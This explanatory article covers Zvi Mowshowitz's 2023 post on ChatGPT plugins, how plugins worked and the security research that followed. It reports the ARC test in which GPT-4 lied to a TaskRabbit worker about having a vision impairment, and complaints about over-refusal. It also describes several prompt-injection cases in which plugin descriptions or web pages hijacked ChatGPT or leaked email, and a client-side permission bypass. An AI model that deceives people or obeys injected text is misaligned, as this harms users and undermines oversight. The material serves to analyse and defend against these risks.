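# Zvi Mowshowitz's "GPT-4 Plugs In": ChatGPT plugins and the risks of tool use, March 2023

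## What did OpenAI launch in March 2023, and how did a plugin work?

"GPT-4 Plugs In" is a short post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz about ChatGPT plugins, which let OpenAI's chatbot read the web, run code and use other companies' services. OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023, nine days after it released GPT-4, then its most capable language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece). Mowshowitz published his post on 27 March on his WordPress and Substack sites and on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk.

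Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, consists largely of long roundups of AI news. According to his former teammate, the game designer Justin Gary, he previously played *Magic: The Gathering* professionally, bet on sports and traded at firms such as Jane Street. When the podcast host Patrick McKenzie suggested calling him a public intellectual in *Bet on it*, Mowshowitz added "rogue journalist about AI". He writes fast and warns subscribers that he often corrects posts after sending them, as he did with "GPT-4 Plugs In".

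GPT-4 was trained on text that ended in September 2021, and as released it could not look anything up or act outside the chat window. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), explained that a language model can only emit text, so another process has to carry out any useful instructions the text contains. A user who asked GPT-4 for a travel plan could get a sensible-looking one, but it would not be based on current flight schedules, and the user would have to book everything by hand. Mowshowitz thought these limits often destroyed most of the model's value for everyday purposes. For many of his own purposes, he was using Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, or Google's chatbot Bard.

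### The launch

On 23 March, OpenAI released plugins as an alpha, an early test version, with a waitlist. It first let in a small number of developers and subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, and planned to widen access as it learned more. It also meant to offer plugins later to developers who used its models through its API. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of requests that one program accepts from another. OpenAI's API already let outside developers send text to its models, including GPT-4, from their own software and get text back.

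A plugin was an outside tool or service that ChatGPT could call during a conversation. Twelve companies had built the first ones. Ten of them offered travel search (Expedia and KAYAK), restaurant booking (OpenTable), grocery delivery (Instacart), online shopping (Klarna and Shopify), workplace messaging (Slack), legal and political data (FiscalNote), language teaching (Speak) and help with organising family life (Milo). The other two, Wolfram and Zapier, drew most of the attention. Wolfram's plugin gave ChatGPT a computation engine, a large gain for a model that was unreliable at arithmetic. Zapier's linked ChatGPT to the user's other applications. In *AI #5*, his roundup of the same week, Mowshowitz described it as the one that "hooks up to all of your accounts including your email".

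OpenAI hosted two plugins itself, a web browser and a code interpreter. It also published the code for a retrieval plugin, which any developer could run on their own server to let ChatGPT search a private collection of notes, emails or company files. The plugin uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from passages of text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The developer stores the documents' embeddings in a database. When a user asks a question, the plugin finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds them to the conversation. The plugin does not affect anything outside the chat. OpenAI saw privacy as the main risk, since anything the developer puts in the database can appear in a user's session.

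### One call, step by step

To make a third-party plugin, a developer needed a web service with an API, new or existing, and two text files that describe it. One file is the specification. It lists the requests the service accepts, the data each request has to contain and the form of the reply. The other is the manifest, a kind of label for the plugin. OpenAI's announcement printed a complete one for a made-up to-do list manager, and it runs to about a dozen lines. Its main entries are these:

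| Field | Entry in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| name_for_human | "TODO Manager" | the name on the user's screen |
| name_for_model | "todo_manager" | the name the model uses |
| description_for_human | "Manages your TODOs!" | a line for users choosing a plugin |
| description_for_model | "An app for managing a user's TODOs" | the text from which the model works out when the plugin is relevant |
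| api | a link | the location of the specification |
| auth | "none" | whether, and how, the service checks who is calling |

The remaining lines hold a version number, a logo, a link to legal information and a contact address.

The model uses a plugin's description to decide when to call it, a job that a programmer would ordinarily do in code. KAYAK's manifest contains one English sentence about searching for flights, stays and rental cars, and the model matches the user's question against it. Nobody at OpenAI had to write a rule that sends questions about flights to KAYAK. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, examined the files of 268 plugins in the summer of 2023 and reprinted a simplified version of KAYAK's. The important parts of the specification are in plain English too. For example, it describes the starting airport of a flight search as something the service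 will approximate if the request omits it.

Stephen Wolfram, whose company built the Wolfram plugin, gave the simplest example of a call on the day of the launch. The question was how far it is from Tokyo to Chicago. He had tried it on ChatGPT in January, without a plugin, and got a wrong answer. With the plugin the answer was right. Combining his account, Wolfram, in *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!*, with the general life cycle that Iqbal and colleagues set out, the call went like this:

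1. The user enables the Wolfram plugin when starting a conversation.
2. ChatGPT places the plugin's description and its list of possible requests in the model's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. (Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Plugins that the user has not enabled take up no room there.
3. The user types the question. The model can now continue the text in two ways, with an ordinary answer or with a request to the plugin. The description steers that choice, and so did some training, though how much the training mattered became a point of dispute under Mowshowitz's post.
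4. The model generates the request. In this case it is a query for Wolfram|Alpha, the company's question-answering engine, which accepts ordinary English. The request is still only text. ChatGPT's surrounding software sends it over the internet to Wolfram's server, and so supplies the "other process" that GPT-4 had lacked.
5. Wolfram|Alpha computes the distance and sends back the result as text, which enters the context window and works there as a further piece of prompt.
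6. The model generates a reply to the user that draws on the result. A box marked "Used Wolfram" opens to show the query and what came back, so that the user can check that ChatGPT invented nothing.

Engadget's *ChatGPT's new plugins will deliver real-time stats* (2023) quotes OpenAI's description of the model as an "intelligent API caller". In OpenAI's example, a user asks where to stay in Paris for a couple of nights, and the model may call a hotel plugin and work the data it receives into an answer.

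Iqbal and colleagues point out that users interact with plugins directly only when logging in to a service, and that everything else passes through ChatGPT. ChatGPT's request to the plugin can also include information the user didn't type, such as their country and state.

One question can lead ChatGPT to call a plugin several times. When Wolfram asked for a comparison of the temperatures in Timbuktu and New York, ChatGPT called the plugin once for each place. When he asked how big Mercury is, the first reply was about the wrong Mercury, so ChatGPT sent another query. The plugin also runs programs written in the Wolfram Language, which can lead to longer exchanges. If the code produces many errors, the model can generate a corrected version, submit it and check the new result, with no human step in between.

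Wolfram's team had to steer all this in English. They wrote a "plugin prompt", a set of standing instructions for the model, and found that they had to be insistent. One instruction, with the key words in capitals, forbids underscores between words in variable names, but ChatGPT sometimes used them anyway. It also sometimes failed to use the plugin at all. Given a string of letters, it correctly guessed that they were meant to be a DNA sequence but didn't call the plugin until the user typed "Use Wolfram". Wolfram compared the work to wrangling animals. An instruction in a plugin prompt only makes the desired behaviour more likely, whereas ordinary software either accepts an instruction or reports an error.

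### What the safeguards restricted

OpenAI put different limits on the browser, the code interpreter and the third-party plugins, and these limits are easy to confuse.

OpenAI limited its text-only browser to GET requests, which ask a server for a page. The browser could not send POST requests, which submit information to a server, so ChatGPT could read a shop's price list but could not submit an order form. OpenAI wrote that this "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain kinds of risk, which is fair, because even a GET request sends the server some information, if only in the address. The browser found pages through Microsoft's Bing search and relied on Bing's filters to keep out problematic content. It ran in a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's systems and showed users which sites it had visited. It also obeyed robots.txt files, in which website owners list the pages that automated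 visitors should not access.

The code interpreter let the model write programs in Python and run them on OpenAI's servers. This was useful for solving mathematical problems, analysing and charting data, and converting files from one format to another. Users could upload files and download the results. The programs ran in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and OpenAI blocked all connections from it to the internet. Each session had capped computing resources and some temporary disk space, and lasted no longer than the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that blocking the internet made the tool less useful, but called this "the right initial tradeoff".

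Neither of OpenAI's own tools, working as designed, could send an email or buy a plane ticket. Third-party plugins handled such actions, and OpenAI presented them as a "safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world". The announcement does not explain this choice, but the design suggests a reason. A plugin call can make only the requests listed in its specification, and the partner company's server can refuse them, whereas code with unrestricted internet access can attempt anything. OpenAI also set rules for plugin developers, which Iqbal and colleagues collected from its documentation. Plugins had to use encrypted connections, communicate only with their own web domain, authenticate users before acting on their behalf, and include a confirmation step for any request that might change a user's data.

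The GET restriction did not apply to these plugins. Even KAYAK's flight search, which changes nothing, uses POST. What ChatGPT could do through a plugin depended entirely on what the plugin's maker chose to expose. The AI safety researcher davidad (2023) remarked on Twitter the day after the launch that OpenAI had cut the interpreter off from the internet for safety while partnering with Zapier, whose plugin would let ChatGPT carry out over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that red-teamers, people who test a system by trying to make it fail or do harm, had found several ways plugins could be abused if released without safeguards.

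### How Mowshowitz's post proceeds

Mowshowitz begins the post enthusiastic about plugins, which he calls "super cool and super useful". He thought they would close the gaps that had kept him from using GPT-4 for much of what he calls "mundane utility", the ordinary, practical uses of AI.

Mowshowitz then turns to safety, quoting the announcement's assurances a few sentences at a time and answering each, mostly with sarcasm. He took the same tone in *AI #5*, where he wrote that GPT-4 had by then been out for more than a week, "so this was a clear, safe, deliberate pace". In the last part, "Ships That Have Sailed", he complicates his own complaint by asking how much new risk plugins had really brought, since developers could already connect GPT-4 to almost anything through the API.

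## Why did Mowshowitz doubt that the launch was safe?

In *GPT-4 Plugs In*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's assurances and answers most of them with a joke, leaving some of his reasoning unstated. Some of his objections are about ordinary computer security, specifically who can read a user's data and who can give orders to software that has access to it. Others are about what the model might do by itself once it had tools. Findings from 2023 support the security objections much better than the ones about the model.

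### A bad week for OpenAI's security

His first piece of evidence came from a Twitter user called rez0__, who had been hacking ChatGPT's API. *ChatGPT Plug-ins* (2023), a blog post that collects early reactions to the launch, reproduces the report. According to rez0__, a slightly altered request would reveal more than 80 unreleased plugins, and the only checks on who could use them ran on the user's own computer, where the user could bypass them. "Sounds secure," Mowshowitz wrote. The flaw was small in itself, because rez0__ reported reaching unfinished plugins and not other people's data. But checking permissions on the company's servers is basic security practice, and OpenAI was about to ask users for access to their email.

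Mowshowitz then complains that people build everything to do with AI in the programming language Python, as if they wanted someone to steal their data, and mentions "that other little issue that happened recently". He very probably meant the leak that a bug in a Python library caused on 20 March, three days before the plugin launch. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023), ChatGPT's server kept a pool of open connections to a store of user information, and used each connection for one request after another. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its answer stayed in the connection, and the next person's request could pick it up. That Monday morning, OpenAI changed its server and accidentally caused a spike in cancellations.

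A bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of strangers' chats. It may also have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of cards, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached anyone else. It fixed the bug, contacted the affected subscribers and apologised. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, one reader cited the leaked titles as a reason not to trust OpenAI with email and bank data.

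### The wrong kind of problem?

Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's disclosure that its red-teamers had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions or misuse the information they received. OpenAI said it was using these findings to restrict risky behaviour, show users more of what plugins were doing, and decide how gradually to give people access.

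Prompt injection, the least familiar item on that list, happens when a model treats text in a web page, email or document as an instruction, even though its user never gave it. A plugin's output goes into the same context window as the user's words, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart. Unlike an ordinary program, a language model that fetches a web page might obey sentences on it, and with plugins it could act on them.

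Mowshowitz thought the testers had found plenty of problems but were "checking for the wrong kind of problem". He does not say in the post what the right kind would have been, but he had written about it at length in *AI #4*, his roundup of the week GPT-4 came out. There he went through the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's risks and how it had tested for them. He was most interested in a set of tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that OpenAI had given early access.

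ARC tested whether GPT-4 could replicate and gather resources by itself. The researchers put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. They investigated whether this program, given a cloud computing account and a little money, could make more money, set up more copies and make itself harder to shut down. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep automated programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model, which the researchers had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

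Overall, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of it. The word "probably" appalled Mowshowitz. He compared it to saying that an experiment probably won't ignite the atmosphere, and argued that nobody should deploy a model until "probably" became "definitely", or at least "almost certainly".

He was nevertheless very pleased that OpenAI had commissioned the tests. But ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose), although he expected outsiders to do so with the explicit aim of making it seek power. ARC also did not test the version that OpenAI released, which solved some problems better and could take in more text. Mowshowitz warned that it is risky to check a model's capabilities, improve them and then release it without a second check. Paul Christiano of ARC described the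 work as practice in running evaluations, not yet convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities, and Mowshowitz agreed. He also agreed with the researcher John Wentworth that the bar for stopping a release should be somewhat below a full demonstration of a dangerous ability, because developers should already hold back a model that almost has it.

Mowshowitz's jibe about the wrong kind of problem makes sense in light of *AI #4*. OpenAI's list for plugins covers misuse by criminals and hostile websites, but nothing like ARC's question about what the model would do for itself. Plugins were also the sort of later improvement he had warned about. In its announcement, OpenAI named "misaligned actions taken by the model" as a risk but did not mention repeating the autonomy tests.

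The charge is still only partly fair. ARC's loop had already let the model run code and pursue a goal over many steps, so the negative result applied to more than a chatbot that could only produce text. The harms that researchers later found in plugins that year were also mostly of the kinds on the red-teamers' list, so the testers had looked for the problems a ChatGPT subscriber was likely to face in the summer of 2023. But Mowshowitz cared more about a habit of testing that would still work when a model was dangerous, and a list of email scams is little evidence of such a habit.

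### Restrictions with a way round

Mowshowitz wrote of the browser's read-only limit, "I wonder how long that restriction will last." He accepted that cutting the code interpreter off from the internet was a real restriction that made it less useful. But he objected that users could get around both limits by turning on a different plugin that did what these tools could not. davidad had made the same point about Zapier.

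Each third-party plugin accepted only the requests in its specification, but that didn't prevent the misuse of permitted requests. A plugin might properly accept a request to send an email, for example, and the request would look the same whether the user wanted it or a sentence on a web page had led the model to make it. OpenAI had also restricted its tools separately, while the model could use them together. Iqbal and colleagues observed that all the plugins a user had enabled ran in the context of one conversation, which helped them cooperate but also exposed the user's dealings with one plugin to another.

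Zapier bothered Mowshowitz more than any other plugin at the launch. He wrote that it "essentially hooks GPT up to all your private information and accounts", with no limit on what the model may do there. He exaggerates, since a user had to enable the plugin and OpenAI required plugins to authenticate people before acting for them. But even a careful user who took both steps would have let the model read private messages and act on them, and the model could be fooled by text.

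Mowshowitz weighed the risk of such access more soberly in *AI #5*, where he discussed a start-up's assistant rather than ChatGPT. The assistant would write a new app every time its user wanted something done, with all of the user's permissions. He thought it would be very valuable if it worked, and said he'd be very curious to try it if someone convinced him that there were no security issues. He did not join the waitlist, reasoning that the yearly probability of a data breach or identity theft would not have to be very high to make the assistant a net loss.

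Mowshowitz gave no figures, but the reasoning is an expected-value calculation. Let *B* be what the assistant is worth to the user in a year, *L* the loss from a serious breach and *p* the chance of one in that year. Sharing the accounts is worthwhile only if *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, so *p* must be below *B*/*L*. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant is worth $300 a year and that identity theft would mean a loss of $15,000 in money and trouble. The break-even chance is then 2% a year. Anyone who thinks the real figure for a new company is 3% should decline, even though they would expect no serious breach in 97 years out of 100.

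The risk also grows with the number of companies that hold a user's credentials. If ten companies each have an independent 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Mowshowitz concluded that the number of companies able to lose all his credentials was not going to be zero, and that "the next best number is one". This is presumably why he was more willing to wait for the assistants that Google and Microsoft were promising, since a person whose email is already with Google adds no new company by using Google's assistant. He also mentioned Rewind, a program that recorded what its user did and could recall it later. He judged it safer but less useful because it took no actions.

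People who already used Zapier had taken on much of the risk, so for them only the increase from plugins counts. But prompt injection adds a way to lose data without a breach, since an attacker only has to get the right text in front of the model.

### Too much filtering

Mowshowitz also complained of too much filtering, because the browser relied on Bing's filters. He had assumed that GPT-4's reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human judgements of a model's answers to decide what to reward in training, would already keep out most problematic content. He called the content "doubly censored" and wondered whether ChatGPT would refuse to read users' own documents back to them. He feared that the best tools for dealing with the world would treat everyone as a twelve-year-old, and that this would drive people to open-source models.

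Mowshowitz had collected examples from the GPT-4 system card in *AI #4*. OpenAI's list of prompts that someone could use to mislead people included a request for roast jokes, which insult a guest of honour for fun. An early version of GPT-4 wrote the jokes, and the released version refused. Mowshowitz understood why a company would prefer the refusal, but not how the jokes counted as disinformation. He also pictured television detectives complaining that GPT never answered their questions, because stopping money laundering requires much the same information as doing it.

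Mowshowitz could consistently want both fewer refusals and more caution about plugins, because filters limit what a model will talk about, while his security worries were about what it could access. He also believed that people would keep finding ways around the refusals, so this kind of safety would never make a model safe "in any meaningful sense". Open-source alternatives were becoming easier to make. In *AI #5* Mowshowitz reported on Dolly, a small model that its makers had taught to follow instructions with three hours of extra training, at trivial cost. But he offered no evidence that refusals drove people to such models, and low price and privacy are at least as likely reasons. Safe modes on web search were also already familiar to people who used search engines.

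### Nine days

The system card OpenAI had just published for GPT-4 helps explain the sarcasm in *AI #5* about a safe and deliberate pace. In it, OpenAI worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that releasing GPT-4 would intensify competition, weaken safety standards and bring more powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before releasing the model. It also asked expert forecasters what might help. According to *AI #4*, they predicted that delaying another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would quieter publicity. Mowshowitz wrote a short comic dialogue in which OpenAI hears the advice to delay and says sorry, no. OpenAI connected GPT-4 to the web nine days after releasing it.

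Nine days was the time between the two announcements, though, not the time OpenAI spent on plugins. Engineers at two companies had worked on the Wolfram plugin alone, and the red-teaming came before the launch. The gap is better evidence of how long the world had to get used to GPT-4 than of how carefully OpenAI had prepared.

The speed also caused unease inside OpenAI. By mid-April 2023 Jan Leike, who led work there on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), had publicly asked people to "pause and think" before rushing to build language models into every part of the economy. He called the technology immature, said that nobody understood how it worked, and warned of correlated failures, in which many systems built on the same models go wrong together. Plugins were a very direct way of building language models into the economy, though he was not talking about them in particular.

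OpenAI had a serious case for releasing plugins when it did. Red-teamers can test only what they think of, and some faults appear only when people start using a system with their own accounts for real tasks. A small alpha limits how many people these faults can hurt, and the company can widen, narrow or withdraw access as it learns. OpenAI said it was rolling plugins out gradually to study their "real-world use, impact, and safety and alignment challenges", and it invited outside researchers to apply for access and submit their own safety evaluations. It also noted that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. Without plugins, people would have kept connecting language models to other software themselves, with nobody red-teaming the result. Access to outside sources also has safety benefits, because users can check an answer that comes with a link.

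One commenter on Mowshowitz's post took a grimmer version of this view. Since companies were going to build these systems anyway, the commenter preferred them to be "terribly broken" now, while the stakes were low, so that the public would learn how hard such models are to steer. Another doubted that people would learn this lesson, arguing that OpenAI had gone ahead despite already knowing as much as the public was likely to find out, and that people might just get used to regular privacy breaches, ransomware and serious attacks on infrastructure.

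These positions differ in whether a company acts on what it learns before it widens access. By 6 June, less than eleven weeks after the launch, the plugin selection had grown from the initial twelve partner plugins to a store with 268.

### What researchers found in the plugin store

Iqbal and colleagues downloaded the manifests of those 268 plugins and as many of the specifications as they could, and studied them, along with a few later additions, until 31 July. They started from attacks that researchers had documented on the web, on phones and on connected household devices, and worked out which of these plugins, users and OpenAI could carry out against one another. Then they read the files by hand. If a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it and tried it in ChatGPT, and they revised their list of attacks as they went. They mounted no attacks themselves. Their counts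 are of plugins that could do a certain kind of harm:

| Possible harm | Plugins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting users' data | 35 | PDF Exporter received whole conversations, in one test including login details |
| Taking over a user's account elsewhere | 27 | Two different developers listed a plugin called Upskillr, with identical code |
| Capturing all requests on a topic | 14 | Expedia told ChatGPT to "ALWAYS" use its plugin for travel questions |
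| Capturing requests meant for others | 12 | Lexi Shopper received a request from a user who had asked for no third-party service |
| Taking over the ChatGPT session | 6 | AMZPRO made ChatGPT reply in English to a question in Urdu |
| Taking over a user's machine | 2 | ChatSSHPlug asked for users' passwords or private keys |

Another 37 plugins had the potential to manipulate users, for instance through slanted or false recommendations.

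Several of these cases support Mowshowitz's remark that plain English is hardly "the way to write secure code". AMZPRO helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, and its own description included an instruction to answer in English. ChatGPT followed it for the rest of the session, even though the user had enabled the plugin but never called it. Expedia, one of the launch partners, needed only a pushy sentence in its description to get ChatGPT to send it travel questions without asking, although two rival travel plugins were enabled in the same chat. In ordinary code, typing a function's name in capitals doesn't make a program choose it over a competitor's.

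The study found OpenAI's review process "frail", partly because developers ran plugins on their own servers and could change a plugin's behavior after OpenAI had approved it. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed. Iqbal and colleagues recommended that OpenAI host the code itself, isolate plugins from one another and give users permission controls like those on a phone.

They did not claim that the maker of a risky plugin had meant any harm, since the risk could come from a bug, sloppy privacy practice or a badly defined interface. PDF Exporter, for example, had to receive a conversation to turn it into a PDF. The table doesn't measure how many people lost data or money, but it does show that the openings Mowshowitz suspected existed and were common.

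Some of the danger soon became more concrete. In May 2023, according to *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (2023), Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page could lead ChatGPT to disclose a user's private email. *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* describes a case that seems to have been an accident. A user found that ChatGPT, with the Chat with Code plugin enabled, had unexpectedly posted an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's rules already required plugins to get confirmation before such an action. A few hours after the story reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular technology forum, OpenAI removed the plugin for breaking this rule, but other plugins remained vulnerable. OpenAI had promised to learn from real use, and it did so here, but members of the public found the problem.

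Iqbal and colleagues sent OpenAI their findings before publishing them. OpenAI thanked them and replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers wrote back that the issues put users and plugin makers at risk, as well as the platform. At least one plugin maker told them that it had already reported its problem to OpenAI, that only OpenAI could fix it, and that OpenAI had not.

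## Did plugins add anything that developers could not already do?

After mocking OpenAI for several paragraphs for connecting GPT-4 to people's accounts, Zvi Mowshowitz ends his post by countering that developers could already do this through the API with only "slightly more effort". They could call GPT-4 from any Python program, feed its answers back in as new prompts and leave the loop running. If GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, the danger began when OpenAI gave developers access.

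The post's best argument is that developers could already do what plugins do, and the way plugins work supports it. A plugin call is text that ordinary software sends to a server, and a competent programmer could write such software without OpenAI's help. AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal over many steps, came out within days of the post and worked through the API, without ChatGPT plugins.

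Mowshowitz overstated how open the API was. He wrote that OpenAI was doing nothing "that can't be done by the user", but in March 2023 developers had to join a waitlist to use GPT-4 in their own software. The waitlist still existed in mid-June, according to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). OpenAI didn't open the model to every developer with a record of payment until July, and by then millions had asked for access, according to its *GPT-4 API general availability*. Plugins also had a waitlist, though, so at first neither route was open to everyone.

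The argument also works better for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants to build a spam machine can write the code, and OpenAI's limits on the ChatGPT browser would hardly slow them down. But most subscribers who lose private emails to a prompt injection would never have written a program to connect GPT-4 to their email, and took the risk only because ChatGPT made it easy.

### Four ways to add risk anyway

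Mowshowitz lists four ways plugins could still make things worse, beginning with ease of use. Plugins required no programming, and he expected people to trust the results more and to treat this setup as the default. A LessWrong commenter argued that people who have to work out for themselves how to give a model access to their files have time to wonder why nobody sells this as a product, and will either stop or take extreme precautions. Once OpenAI offers it, the commenter added, people who aren't tech-savvy will assume that "someone smart has thought this through".

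This is plausible, although the commenter offered no evidence, and plenty of skilled programmers are careless. There is slight support for it in a guide to plugins from MIT Sloan, the business school, which advised readers to be cautious about signing up for third-party services because OpenAI did not directly verify them. The school presumably expected some readers to assume that OpenAI did.

Mowshowitz also expected people to build many more such connections, because plugins were easier to set up and could reach ChatGPT's paying subscribers. A programmer who connected GPT-4 to a shopping site through the API had to find users separately. The plugin store's rapid growth in the spring of 2023 fits this prediction well.

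Mowshowitz spends only one sentence on his worry that everyone could get into "very bad habits", but the end of the post suggests what he had in mind. Many new AI products, following Google's Bard and Microsoft's Copilot, asked people to share all their information so that the model had the necessary context, and often to grant all their permissions so that it could act by itself. He had no idea how anyone could be in a position to trust that. Even if GPT-4 was harmless, people could carry these habits over to later, more capable systems.

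Plugins could still add something new if OpenAI trained the model to use them, because outside developers could not easily copy that ability. Mowshowitz missed this possibility at first and added it after a reader objected.

He also remarks that the launch taught everyone something about "how much safety is actually being valued". This is in tension with his API argument, because if plugins added little risk, releasing them reveals little about how OpenAI weighs risk. The remark still has some force, because OpenAI warned of "significant new risks" in its own announcement and went ahead within days of releasing GPT-4.

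### The correction

Mowshowitz had presumed that plugins worked by prompting alone, meaning that OpenAI put a description of each tool in the model's context window, which any developer could do. A LessWrong commenter called this "straight misinformation". The commenter argued that a model that only reads about a tool will keep making the same mistakes with it, because reading a description does not change the model. OpenAI could change the model through reinforcement learning, by rewarding it in training for tool calls that work, and the commenter inferred from Wolfram's blog post that OpenAI was doing so. Developers could not do the same because OpenAI did not yet let them fine-tune GPT-4.

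In response to the commenter, Mowshowitz went to Wolfram's post and read that ChatGPT had been taught when to use the Wolfram plugin. He revised his post to say that plugins were "substantially stronger than improvised alternatives" because they reduced complexity and confusion and used less of the context window. He still did not expect a large fundamental shift from what a developer could achieve through careful prompting and repeated attempts, but he thought the difference for users would be huge.

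Another reader asked whether OpenAI had said any of this. The commenter admitted to inferring it because plugins "would simply not work otherwise". The commenter added that many plugin descriptions ran to 1,000 tokens or more, while GPT-4's standard context window held about 8,000, so eight plugins would fill the window before the user typed anything.

Someone pointed out in reply that users had to switch plugins on, and that those left off took up no space. ChatGPT allowed at most three in a session, according to MIT Sloan, so three descriptions of 1,000 tokens would use three-eighths of the window and leave about 5,000 tokens for the conversation, which is cramped but workable. Someone else in the thread suspected that the plugin version had a window of 32,000 tokens, because it still seemed to retain the first file in a conversation of more than 18,000. A 1,000-token description would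 take up only about 3% of that larger window. Either way, the length of the descriptions does not show that plugins needed special training.

OpenAI and Wolfram provide better evidence that ChatGPT was trained to use plugins. The commenter quoted OpenAI's description of the plugin version as "an experimental model that knows when and how to use plugins". Wolfram, whose engineers had worked with OpenAI's, wrote that ChatGPT had learned in training when to use outside tools. But OpenAI also said that ChatGPT lists the enabled plugins in the prompt, with documentation for using each one.

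These accounts are compatible. OpenAI probably trained the model to call tools in general, perhaps with some practice on the launch partners' plugins, and left the details of each plugin to the prompt. It could hardly have done otherwise for plugins that other companies wrote after the training ended. The training was also far from finished. ChatGPT still sometimes ignored the plugin prompt, and Wolfram expected that either more training or a better prompt would eventually fix the cases where it failed to call his plugin. Mowshowitz therefore seems to have overcorrected when he wrote that plugins saved part of the context window, since the documentation for every enabled plugin still had to fit inside it.

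Any advantage the training gave ChatGPT did not last long. On 13 June 2023, less than twelve weeks after the plugin launch, OpenAI gave developers new versions of GPT-4 and its cheaper model GPT-3.5, fine-tuned for "function calling". A developer describes a function to the model, such as one that sends an email and needs a recipient and a message. If a user then asks to invite Anya for coffee, the model writes a call with the recipient and message filled in, and the developer's software carries it out. OpenAI had fine-tuned the models to detect when a call was needed and to format it correctly, and presented this as a more reliable way to connect them to outside tools.

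This supports the commenter, since OpenAI evidently thought that training worked better than prompting. It also supports Mowshowitz's guess that plugins were not fundamentally different from what developers could do. But the safeguards did change, because OpenAI required plugin makers to include a confirmation step and only recommended one to developers using function calling.

One reader of Mowshowitz's post had thought from the start that plugins were a minor development. This reader argued that it mattered more that programmers would be able to put "intelligent rule-followers" inside ordinary software, to follow nuanced instructions and call other procedures. Nobody had seriously tried this with human staff, who would have been far too slow and expensive.

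Mowshowitz also learned, to his surprise, that people could use the new plugins with other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. This worked because a program can put a plugin's files in any model's prompt. He took it as further confirmation that plugins had not changed the models' underlying capabilities. A working demonstration shows that a model can use a plugin without OpenAI's special training, but not how often its calls succeed. People could also use these services this way without any of the protections OpenAI had built into ChatGPT.

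### "Wolfram means Can Do Math"

Mowshowitz says little about the value of the Wolfram plugin beyond "Wolfram means Can Do Math". Davis and Aaronson (2023) tested such claims in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had often been sceptical of OpenAI. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was on leave to work there. They wrote 105 original problems and, between late June and early August 2023, gave them to GPT-4 once with the Wolfram plugin and once with OpenAI's code interpreter.

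Davis wrote 32 "arbitrary numerical" problems, which mostly combine elementary science with tedious calculation. One asks for the mass of chlorine gas in a triangular prism at the freezing point of mercury. He also wrote 53 "calculation-free" questions that a person could answer without pencil and paper, such as what an astronaut standing on the Moon would see during an eclipse. Aaronson's 20 "motivated numerical" problems are questions somebody might actually wonder about, such as how the weight of all the uranium ever mined compares with that of all the gold.

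A year later, Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same problems to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how many problems each system got completely right:

| Problem set | Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram, 2023 | GPT-4 with code interpreter, 2023 | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical | 32 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
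| Calculation-free | 53 | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Motivated numerical | 20 | 13 | 12 | 18 |

GPT-4 with Wolfram scored 8.25 on the arbitrary problems, counting partial credit for three near misses. On the calculation-free problems, also counting partial credit, GPT-4 earned 30.7 of the 53 points with Wolfram and 34.2 with the code interpreter. These results look better than they are, because random guessing would have earned about 22.6 points.

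Wolfram's software could do the mathematics, but problems often arose in what Davis and Aaronson call the "interface", the exchange of requests and results between GPT-4 and the plugin. In one question, GPT-4 called Wolfram|Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then gave up, although it could state the date without a plugin. In a probability problem, Wolfram|Alpha returned an exact fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator. GPT-4 could not estimate the fraction's value and did not request a decimal. In another case, the plugin gave the right distance in metres, but GPT-4 failed to get it converted into astronomical units despite eight calls.

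GPT-4 also used plugins when it didn't need them, and did calculations itself that the plugins would have done more reliably. It once sent Wolfram|Alpha the formula for force, mass times acceleration, and got the same formula back. Given a compound-interest problem and the code interpreter, it worked through the years in text instead of running code, and got the answer wrong.

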